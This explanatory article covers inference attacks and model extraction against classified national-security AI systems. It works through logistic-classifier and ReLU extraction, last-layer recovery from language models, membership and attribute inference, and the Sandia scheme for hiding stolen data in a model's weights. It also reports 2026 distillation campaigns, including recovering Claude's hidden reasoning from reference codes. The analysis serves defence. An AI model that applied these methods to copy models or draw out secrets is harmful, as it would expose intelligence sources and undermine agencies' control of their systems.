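# Protecting classified national-security AI systems against inference attacks and model extraction

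## What is a classified AI system, and who could attack it by asking it questions?

A classified AI system is an AI model, together with its data and software, that holds or processes information a government has formally classified. The United States military and its intelligence agencies run such systems. Most of the publicly known ones are large language models from commercial firms, and officials use them to search, sort and summarise secret material. By choosing questions carefully and studying the answers, a user may be able to copy the model, find out which documents its builders trained it on, or recover facts about the people in those documents. Computer scientists call the copying *model extraction* and attempts to learn about the training data *inference attacks*. The simplest of these attacks don't require a break-in, so anyone with an account and enough time could attempt them.

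### Levels, need-to-know and compartments

*Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which President Barack Obama signed that December, sets the American rules for classifying information. It defines three levels by the harm officials expect from a leak: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage and, if in significant doubt about the level, must pick the lower one.

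To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that he or she is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't entitle someone to read a particular Top Secret document, because the person's work must also require it. An official briefing pamphlet on the nondisclosure agreement (in a copy hosted by The Black Vault, a private archive) makes whoever holds the document responsible for confirming a requester's identity, clearance and need-to-know. That arrangement depends on a human holder who can ask why the document is needed. When an analyst types a question into a model, there is no such person, so no check takes place unless the designers have built an equivalent one into the software.

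Agencies keep their most sensitive material in compartments, which are groups of secrets open only to people individually admitted to them. Under the order, these are called special access programs. Only a few senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level will not protect it. Intelligence agencies run a similar system, known as sensitive compartmented information, for their sources and methods. Two analysts with the same clearance may therefore have no right to read each other's files.

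But the same order also requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions. An agency that protected a model by keeping nearly all its cleared staff away from it would violate that requirement.

Authors mark each portion of a paper document with its classification level, and anyone who later extracts or summarises the text must carry the markings forward. Training a model on the document loses these markings, because the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine what it outputs, have no separate portions to mark.

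### Secrets that appear only in combination

The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that no single fact reveals. For example, someone who reads a fuel delivery schedule, a squadron's leave calendar and a block booking at a hotel near an airfield might work out the date of a deployment. A language model trained on all three could infer the date for anyone who asked.

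The Pentagon acted on a worry of this kind on 30 July 2026, when Amy Henninger, the director of its weapons-testing office, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a Common Access Card, the military's identity card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check.

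The case is an imperfect example of classification by compilation, because nobody formally classified the reports and it is doubtful that anybody could have. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, cites one statute that requires the office's annual report to be unclassified and free of dissemination controls, and another that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. POGO also found on 17 August that the files were still at their old addresses and only the links had gone. The gain in security is hard to see in any case, because a foreign intelligence service has had up to 25 years to save copies.

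Critics suspect that officials want to avoid scrutiny. Government auditors found that the testing office had shrunk from 126 staff to 30, and a letter of 12 August from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) called the decision behind the cuts "costly and reckless". But the stated reasoning is worth taking seriously even if the motive was mixed. Pentagon officials now treat a machine's ability to connect scattered facts as a reason to withhold all of them. This argument applies more strongly to a model trained on secret facts.

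### How commercial models reached classified networks

Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, arrived first. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited for data up to Secret. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the model turned large volumes of raw information into readable intelligence. In the article, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says Claude was more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. She says it ran on top of existing software, was available only in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

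Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over terms of use, and the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to phase out its products. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements to put the systems of seven other firms on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The networks are labelled Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, and Martin reports that both take information up to Secret. That is certain for Level 6 but less so for Level 7, because the Pentagon's public guide to cloud security long stopped at Level 6.

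It is not clear exactly when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other vendors. He said that everything on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates, had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to the BBC's sources, Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been in use the week before, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. These accounts are hard to reconcile,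 and they suggest that it can be hard to establish which models an agency runs and where, which the agency has to know before it can judge what someone could extract from them.

### Where the secrets sit, and what an attacker can ask for

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a *base model*, a general model from which specialised ones are made. The agency then *fine-tunes* it, or trains it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, using 50,000 of its own reports on arms smuggling through a foreign port. It calls the result Heron. Analysts put questions to Heron in a chat window. Before each question reaches the model, the surrounding software looks up recent cables in a document store and adds the relevant passages to the question.

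Secrets now sit in three places. Some are in Heron's weights, because fine-tuning adjusted those numbers to fit the 50,000 reports and may have left whole phrases behind. Others are ordinary text in the document store, where the agency can still set permissions on every file. During a conversation, the prompt also contains secrets in the analyst's question, the pasted passages and any hidden instructions from the system's builders. An administrator can delete a file from the store, and a prompt drops out of use when the session ends, though a copy may survive in the logs. But nobody can identify the weights that hold a particular report and remove them.

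Kahn describes Claude as a chatbot on top of other software, which suggests that most of the secrets it handled were in the store and the prompt. The Pentagon also plans to train some models on classified data, which would put secrets in those models' weights as well.

*Model extraction* means copying a model's weights or behaviour by querying it. Someone who sends Heron a hundred thousand questions and trains a second model on the answers is extracting it. (Training one model on another's outputs is also called distillation, and is often done with permission.) If the attacker can get the answers off the network, the copy may still answer questions about the port long after the account has closed.

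*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose a counter-intelligence officer in the port's country holds a memo that a harbour clerk typed in March. He gets an accomplice inside the agency to test whether Heron predicts the memo's wording better than similar text it wasn't trained on. He already knows what the memo says, but a positive result suggests that the agency has a copy, and so that somebody in the harbour office passed it on. The executive order addresses this sort of harm by letting an American agency refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is itself classified, but a successful membership inference gets around that refusal.

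*Attribute inference* means working out an unknown fact about a training record by using the model and what is already known about that record. The officer has learned, perhaps from other leaks, that the agency's source joined the port authority in 2019 and works nights, and he wants to know which department the source works in. His accomplice enters the same sentence into Heron once for each department, changing only the department name, and sees which version the model gives the highest probability.

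A more direct method is *training-data extraction*, which makes a model output passages it memorised in training. If it works on Heron, the officer can read the report about his clerk without needing the statistics.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US government's standards institute, NIST, gives these terms some official standing. It has separate lists for predictive systems, which sort or score things, and generative systems such as chatbots. Under privacy compromises, the predictive list has model extraction, membership inference, reconstruction of training data, and property inference, which concerns facts about a dataset as a whole. Attribute inference has no entry of its own in the index. The generative list keeps membership inference and adds data extraction. Heron's builders would also have to consider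 its entries for prompt extraction, leaks from other users' interactions, and the compromise of connected resources, which would cover a document store. The generative list omits model extraction, even though distillation works on chatbots.

### An early warning from a weapons laboratory

Researchers inside the American nuclear-weapons complex had described most of these threats years before Claude reached a secret network. In *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, a June 2019 slide presentation subtitled "Machine Learning is a Leaky Black Box", Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019) of Sandia National Laboratories described six ways to get training data out of a model. Their running example was a classifier that sorts defects in optical equipment. The second slide names IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, but doesn't explain its part in the work.

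Two of the six threats begin with a tampered training program. Malicious code can compress and encrypt the training data, then write the result as digits into the last decimal places of the model's parameters, where they hardly affect its behaviour. In an example on one slide, a decision threshold of 0.323750 becomes 0.329833, and the final four digits are stolen data. The code can instead add made-up training images whose labels encode a secret picture one bit at a time. Anyone who shows the finished model the same images gets those labels back.

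The remaining threats need no tampering:

- **Memorisation.** A text predictor may have memorised a social security number, and an attacker can draw it out digit by digit. In the slides' illustration the model gives 3 a probability of 0.36 as the first digit, well ahead of the rest. The attacker adds the 3 to the prompt and asks again, and 5 comes out likeliest, at 0.20.
- **Attribute inference.** The attacker knows part of a record and tries every possible value for the missing part. For each value he multiplies how common it is in general by how well it fits the model's output, and he keeps the value with the largest product. A variant works on faces. Starting from a name, he alters an image step by step to raise the model's score for that name, in the illustration from 0.10 to 0.85, and ends up with a representative picture of the person.
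- **Membership inference.** The attacker trains a surrogate model on data of his own. He records how its scores differ between examples it trained on and examples it did not, trains a second model to recognise the difference, and applies that second model to the target's scores.
- **Model stealing.** The attacker has the target label a large pile of unlabelled data and trains a replica on the labels.

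These were teaching examples, most of them from published academic papers, so the numbers illustrate how a method works but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds. One example was Sandia's own work, still in progress, in which the laboratory had recovered the exact thresholds of a decision tree from its answers alone. Kegelmeyer and colleagues concluded that an attacker who can reconstruct the parameters by asking questions can also read whatever somebody hid in their last digits, even if the agency shows users only the answers. The tree on their slides has about ten thresholds, though, while a language model has billions of weights, which are far harder to recover exactly.

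They offered one slide of remedies, which they called "a distressingly shallow set of ideas". They recommended learning about differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation outputs, and being wary of other people's code and pre-trained networks. They also recommended using only as many parameters, at only as much precision, as the task needs, and thinking carefully before outputting anything more than a category label. Their last recommendation was to inspect the finished model, though they warned that "tools are scarce". The Pentagon's present practice conflicts with at least two of these recommendations, because it relies on networks that commercial firms trained, and a chatbot that output only category labels would be of little use.

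### Who is in a position to ask

An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the model. *Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. *White-box access* is possession or full view of the weights. Outsiders, insiders and people in between differ greatly in how much of each kind of access they have to a system like Heron.

| Attacker | Access | What helps or hinders |
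|---|---|---|
| Cleared user outside need-to-know | Black-box, through an authorised account | Has months to ask, but under their own name and in the agency's logs |
| Intruder on the network | Black-box with a stolen account; white-box on reaching the server that stores the weights | Must break in first; may find other people's prompts in the logs |
| Vendor staff | White-box to the base model; to the deployed copy only through cleared engineers or updates | Know the design well; need not have seen the fine-tuning data |
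| Partner government's user | Black-box, through a shared system | Answers to another government with its own interests |
| Captor of a fielded device | White-box, if the device stores the weights | Works without logs, query limits or deadlines |
| Outsider with the public version | Black-box to the base model only | Cannot reach secrets the agency added later; can rehearse attacks freely |

The cleared user is the most ordinary of these attackers and probably the one to worry about first. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. The job came with a Top Secret clearance but gave him no reason to study the intelligence itself. He studied it anyway and posted classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to Discord chat groups until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. According to memos prosecutors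 filed in court, his superiors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, told him the next month to stop his "deep dives" into it, and saw him reading material unrelated to his job again in early 2023. He kept his access throughout. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Teixeira needed only a search box and a way to carry text out, not an AI model. His case is evidence that insiders do read far beyond their tasks, and that colleagues can notice this several times without stopping it. A model like Heron would probably make such reading harder to spot. A supervisor can look up which documents somebody opened, but one answer from Heron may draw on dozens of reports and leave only a plausible-looking question in the log.

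In the Anthropic dispute, the courts considered how far vendor staff can reach into a deployed model. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government customers, after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the ruling similarly, and notes that in August a California court had struck down a parallel designation made under a narrower statute. The case mainly concerned the vendor's control over the model's behaviour rather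 than theft of secrets, but a vendor employee would have to use the same access, through training or updates, to plant the kind of backdoor that the Sandia researchers described.

Some American allies already use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays the BBC's reporting in Polish. A Maven account need not give its holder access to every model on the platform, but someone has to decide which models each user can access and enforce those limits.

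An outsider with only a consumer subscription is more of a threat than the last row of the table may suggest. The Pentagon uses commercial frontier models on its classified systems, as Vincent notes, and the public can buy access to closely related models. A prompt that makes the public model reveal its hidden instructions may well work on the classified one, and the outsider can pass it to an accomplice who has an account on the classified system.

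The number of questions an attacker can ask also matters, since extraction may take a great many. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat platform for unclassified work, has no programming interface, so staff cannot connect their own software to it. The lack of an interface would also slow down an attacker who had to type every question by hand.

Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has carried out an inference attack on a classified model. The press reports on these deployments and the lawyers' summaries of the court rulings mention no confirmed case, and the Sandia researchers had none to present in 2019. This is weak evidence of safety. The executive order lets officials classify the vulnerabilities of government systems, so an agency that caught an attacker would have good grounds for keeping quiet about it. The agency might also never have noticed an attacker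 who asked only plausible questions.

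## How does model extraction work, and how much of a model can it copy?

Someone who extracts a model copies either its weights or its behaviour. Copying the weights means recovering the exact numbers, or others that give the same output for every input. Copying the behaviour means building a different model that gives mostly the same answers. Researchers have recovered all the weights of some small models, but the best-known attack on commercial language models recovered a single layer. Behaviour is far easier to copy. In 2026 Anthropic accused a Chinese competitor of copying it in a campaign that peaked at nearly three million questions a day.

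### Four questions for four unknowns

The agency that runs Heron, the imaginary language model fine-tuned on reports about arms smuggling, might also run a much smaller program that scores ships. Suppose this program is a *logistic classifier*, which weighs up a few facts and returns a probability. It looks at whether the ship switched off its tracking transponder (x₁), whether it has called at the port before (x₂) and whether a shell company owns it (x₃). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p that the ship carries arms:

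p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b))

An attacker can undo the last step by computing ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals the total inside the brackets. That leaves four unknowns (three weights and the constant), and four questions are enough to find them.

| Ship the attacker enters | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 0.119 | −2.0 | b = −2.0 |
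| Transponder off | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₁ = 1.5 |
| Called before | 0.076 | −2.5 | w₂ = −0.5 |
| Shell company | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₃ = 3.0 |

The attacker can now score any ship without querying the model again. A smuggler with these numbers would see that ownership matters most and register his next ship to a real company.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that an attacker can copy any logistic classifier with d features using d + 1 queries. In tests on a range of datasets, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They estimated that an attack on Google's service would cost less than ten cents. The number of training records doesn't affect the number of queries needed, so a classifier built from years of secret reporting costs no more to copy than one with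 the same number of features built in an afternoon.

The same team also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on live commercial services. They copied a handwritten-digit recogniser on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML's with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. When they used only the category labels and ignored the probabilities, they could still match the originals on more than 99 percent of inputs, though some models took up to a hundred times as many queries.

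### Training a surrogate

An attacker usually can't solve the equations of a neural network directly, but he can train a second model, a *surrogate*, on the target's outputs until the two models' outputs match. The Sandia slides described this as model stealing.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network that had 2,225 parameters and sorted census records into five categories. After 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with the target on 98.2 percent of real test records but only 94.3 percent of random inputs. After 11,125 queries, it agreed on more than 99.9 percent of both. A copy built from a modest number of queries can therefore match the original on ordinary cases but differ from it on unusual ones. That may not matter to an attacker who just wants a working tool, but one who wants to know how the original treats a rare case, such as a particular type of submarine, has to query it about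 that case.

The attacker in that experiment knew the target's design and saw its probabilities, but surrogate training needs neither, because the surrogate can have a different architecture and can learn from labels or plain text. The method can therefore scale up to the largest language models.

### Finding the bends in a small neural network

Many small neural networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If you change an input steadily, the network's output moves along a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, where the line bends. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these bends to work out the weights.

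The attacker picks a random line through the space of possible inputs and measures the slope of the output at two points on it. If the slopes differ, the output bends somewhere between those points, where a neuron switches on or off, and he keeps halving the interval until he finds the bend. He then measures how much the slope changes there in each input direction. The neurons that didn't switch contribute the same slope on both sides, so they cancel out, and the remaining change comes from the neuron that switched.

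Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 and the network multiplies its output by 5. The neuron switches on at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0, where the slope changes by 10 in the x₁ direction and by −15 in the x₂ direction. The ratio of these changes, −1.5, is also the ratio of the neuron's weights. The attacker can therefore build a neuron that computes x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5, with the constant chosen to make the expression zero at that point, and multiply its output by 10. This copy behaves identically to the original. The attacker can't tell whether the true weights were 2 and −3 or 4 and −6, but this doesn't matter, because doubling the weights and the constant while halving the multiplier gives the same output.

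The attacker also has to find out which side of the bend the neuron is active on, which he does by stepping to either side and seeing where the output stays the same. Once he has every neuron in the first layer, he can compute that layer himself and start on the remaining layers.

Deeper networks are harder to extract. An attacker who finds a bend doesn't know which neuron caused it, or even which layer that neuron is in, as *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) points out. Some of the neuron's weights may also be hidden at that bend because the earlier neurons that feed them are off. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to collect many bends, group those caused by the same neuron, and combine the weights visible at each until none is missing.

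Researchers have been removing the attack's other requirements. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extracted networks using only the final label. Their attack worked on networks with up to 100,000 parameters and took several hours on a single processor core. A team that included the cryptographer Adi Shamir then announced a label-only attack that runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) question that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the network's shape in advance.

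None of these attacks comes close to copying a language model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work only on small or simple ReLU networks. It found them inapplicable to its own larger image-recognition networks, which ran at 16 bits. A language model has billions of weights, tens of thousands of times more than the largest network that Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked. Its users also type words, so they can't vary the input continuously to search for a bend in the output.

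The attack is a more realistic worry for the small, specialised networks that an agency might use to classify radar signals or score cargo. Anyone who captures a device containing such a network may gain an extra advantage by measuring its chip's electromagnetic emissions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes work by Coqueret and colleagues, who used these measurements to see which neurons were on and combined them with the mathematical attack.

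### The last layer of a language model

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it first reduces the prompt to a list of d numbers, where d is the model's *hidden dimension*. Its last layer is a table of weights with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this table by the d numbers to get a raw score, or *logit*, for each token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

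The vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, so each prompt yields 50,000 logits. But the model computes them all from only d numbers, which limits the lists of logits it can produce. Suppose a toy model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. One prompt gives the logits (3, 1, 4, 5) and another gives (1, 2, 3, 0). A third gives (4, 3, 7, 5), the sum of those two lists, and a fourth gives (2, −1, 1, 5), their difference. Every other prompt will also give a weighted sum of the first two lists, so the logits lie in a two-dimensional space even though each list has four numbers.

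An attacker can therefore keep sending prompts and count how many of the resulting lists of logits are linearly independent. The count stops rising when it reaches the hidden dimension, d. These lists also span the same space as the columns of the last layer, so the attacker can reconstruct that layer's table of weights except for an unknown d-by-d mixing of its columns. Other weights in the model could compensate for that mixing without changing any output, so logits alone can't reveal it.

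In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 through the ordinary paid interface. They found that the models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also recovered the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

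For a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and a hidden dimension of 1,024, copying the last layer yields about 51 million weights for $20. But a language model can't run on its last layer alone, and the method doesn't reach the earlier layers. The method also depends on numerical scores, so it fails if the attacker sees only finished text and can't reconstruct the scores. With a classified system, the hidden dimension may be the most useful result for an attacker, because it could help identify which commercial model the agency bought.

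### Distillation on an industrial scale

Distillation is surrogate training applied to language models, with a strong model as the teacher and a weaker one as the student. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The student learns more if its developer can also get the teacher's *reasoning trace*, the steps a modern model writes out before its answer.

In February 2026 three American developers disclosed large campaigns to distil their models without permission, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs. Google published a report on "adversarial distillation". Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting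 and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic described larger campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
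| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Coding and use of tools |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Cleaned-up coding sessions, judgements of quality |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
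| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, hacking skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure | Reasoning traces |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers who run thousands of accounts at once. In February Anthropic described one reseller that had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The September report adds that MiniMax later set up its own reselling service behind a shell company, and that a seventh firm, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations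 with Claude.

Claude doesn't show users its full reasoning, but returns a reference code that stands for the hidden text. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the reasoning. An agency that relies on hiding a model's reasoning from its analysts could be vulnerable to the same method, since ordinary account holders were able to use it just by prompting the model.

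Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the Alibaba figures as Anthropic's claim and notes that Alibaba didn't immediately respond. The American government supported the companies' account in September, when the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun extracted data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

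The advisory is weaker confirmation than it looks. It doesn't make clear how much of its evidence the agencies gathered themselves and how much came from the companies. It also mistakenly includes GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The advisory says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic says the Moonshot campaigns it caught targeted its Opus models. Anthropic describes only Zhipu trying Fable, and says Zhipu then gave up.

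Chinese critics dispute the allegations altogether. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who calls them an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later. Anthropic also has its own interests. It supports export controls on advanced chips, and in February it argued that these campaigns strengthen the case for them.

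Large-scale harvesting probably took place, since several companies and three agencies describe it and the accused firms have offered little specific rebuttal. How much it helped the copiers is much less certain. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't say precisely how large they were.

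### What a public base model gives away

These campaigns targeted models that anyone can buy, and the Pentagon uses commercial models on its classified networks. So a foreign government that wants the general abilities of such a system (summarising, translating, writing code) can distil the public version without access to a classified network. It may not need to distil at all, because OpenAI and Nvidia, two of the firms with Pentagon agreements, have published the complete weights of some of their models. Public reporting doesn't show whether any of those models run on classified networks.

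The agency therefore can't count on keeping Heron's base model secret. It can still protect the weight changes from fine-tuning, the documents in the store, the hidden instructions and the record of analysts' questions. It may also be able to conceal which commercial model it bought and when.

A public base also makes these remaining secrets easier to find. An attacker's accomplice can ask Heron and the public model the same questions and look only at where the answers differ. If the public model gives a vague answer about the port's night shift and Heron gives a detailed one, the difference must come from the agency's training, documents or instructions. An attacker who starts his surrogate from the same base has to teach it only what the agency added, which should take far fewer questions than copying the whole model.

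The number of queries matters on a classified network because an accomplice may have to type each one by hand. At one question a minute, eight hours a day, he would need about 208 working days to ask the hundred thousand questions in the Heron example, and more than 1,200 years to match Alibaba's 151 million. He could not feasibly copy a whole frontier model this way, but he might be able to copy what one narrow fine-tune added. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it doesn't say how many fewer. If the accomplice can connect a program to the model, typing speed no longer limits him, and the agency has to rely on limits and monitoring.

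The ship classifier, by contrast, has no public version, so all of it is secret. It is also small enough for an insider to copy in full in about a minute.

### Why a copy is worth having

A copy lets the attacker continue his attack without querying the target. He can query the copy millions of times on his own computers, where the agency doesn't log or limit his queries, and he can inspect its weights, which he couldn't do with the original.

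Tramèr and colleagues measured how much extracting a model first helps an attacker reconstruct faces from its training data. Their target was a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face by querying the model with one altered image after another, but it needed about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the model with 41,216 queries and then ran the reconstruction on their copy. They recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries, and the results looked the same as those from the real model. The agency's monitors would also have less to notice, because the attacker can choose all 41,216 queries in advance and send them in a single batch.

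*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes extraction as a way into other attacks, including recovering training data and designing inputs that fool the original model. An attacker with a copy of a classified system might use it to work out how to paint a vehicle so that the real model misses it.

The face model was unusually easy to attack, though. It was a simple classifier with a separate set of weights for each person, so copying it meant copying something close to 40 portraits. A student distilled from a language model's answers contains only what it learned from those answers. If Heron memorised a report but never used it in an answer, probing the student probably won't recover the report.

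### Does distillation copy secrets too?

The student's developer never sees the teacher's weights, and text that the teacher never produces can't appear in the training material. This gives some support to an argument a defender might make, that distillation copies only behaviour and so a distilled copy exposes an agency model's skills but not the agency's secrets.

But a question-answering model's behaviour includes stating facts. If Heron tells an analyst that the source works nights in the customs office, that sentence goes into the transcript, and a student model trained on the transcript may repeat it. The attacker can also search the transcripts for names without training a student. If one answer in 10,000 identifies a source, 100,000 answers will contain about ten that do. Answers that are harmless individually may be harmful together, which is also why officials can classify a compilation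 of unclassified facts.

The 2026 campaigns showed how easily prompts can leak secrets, although in this case the secrets went from the companies copying the model to its owner. Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing their own customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic saw them. The requests included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in the Chinese city of Chengdu, some of them outside military sites, and working passwords for a Russian government database connected with the Ministry of Defence. Nobody had set out to steal this material. Users had put it in their prompts. A classified system that pastes passages from its document store into each prompt would expose the same kind of material to anyone who captured the full traffic.

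For some kinds of model, copying the model's behaviour also exposes its training data. A *kernel logistic regression* classifies a new example by comparing it with stored training examples, which are among its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues built one that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, queried it, solved for its parameters, and recovered recognisable versions of the images. This type of model is rare, and a language model doesn't store its training documents this directly.

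Anthropic also reports that, in its experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either subject. Perhaps better reasoning let the distilled model make more use of what it already knew, in which case the finding isn't evidence about whether secrets can be extracted. Or perhaps text about other things transferred knowledge of those subjects, which would be much more worrying for an agency. The first explanation seems more likely, but Anthropic hasn't described the experiments in enough detail to tell.

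The company adds that a teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student. Suppose the agency trains Heron to refuse questions about sources. If Heron always refuses, the transcripts contain no names for the student to learn. But if Heron reveals a name in a few answers out of 100,000, the student may learn the name without learning to refuse, and then anyone who has the student can ask for it.

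## How can an attacker tell whether a record was in the training data, and how often is the attacker right?

Membership inference works because a model usually predicts the records in its training data a little better than similar records outside it. How often the attacker is right depends mostly on how the owner trained the model. Most published attacks do no better than guessing on a large language model's pretraining data. But in 2026 researchers attacked a model fine-tuned on ten thousand news passages and correctly identified 98 percent of the training passages, while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the passages that weren't used in training.

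### The game

Researchers define the attack as a game between the attacker and the model's owner. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give these rules:

1. The owner draws a training set from a larger population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The owner secretly flips a coin. On heads he picks a record from the training set, and on tails he picks a fresh record from the same population.
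3. He shows the record to the attacker.
4. The attacker may query the model and draw other records from the population. He then guesses heads or tails.

Blind guessing is right half the time. An attacker who does better must be getting information from the model, provided that the records in the training data and those outside it come from the same population. Several well-known tests did not meet that condition.

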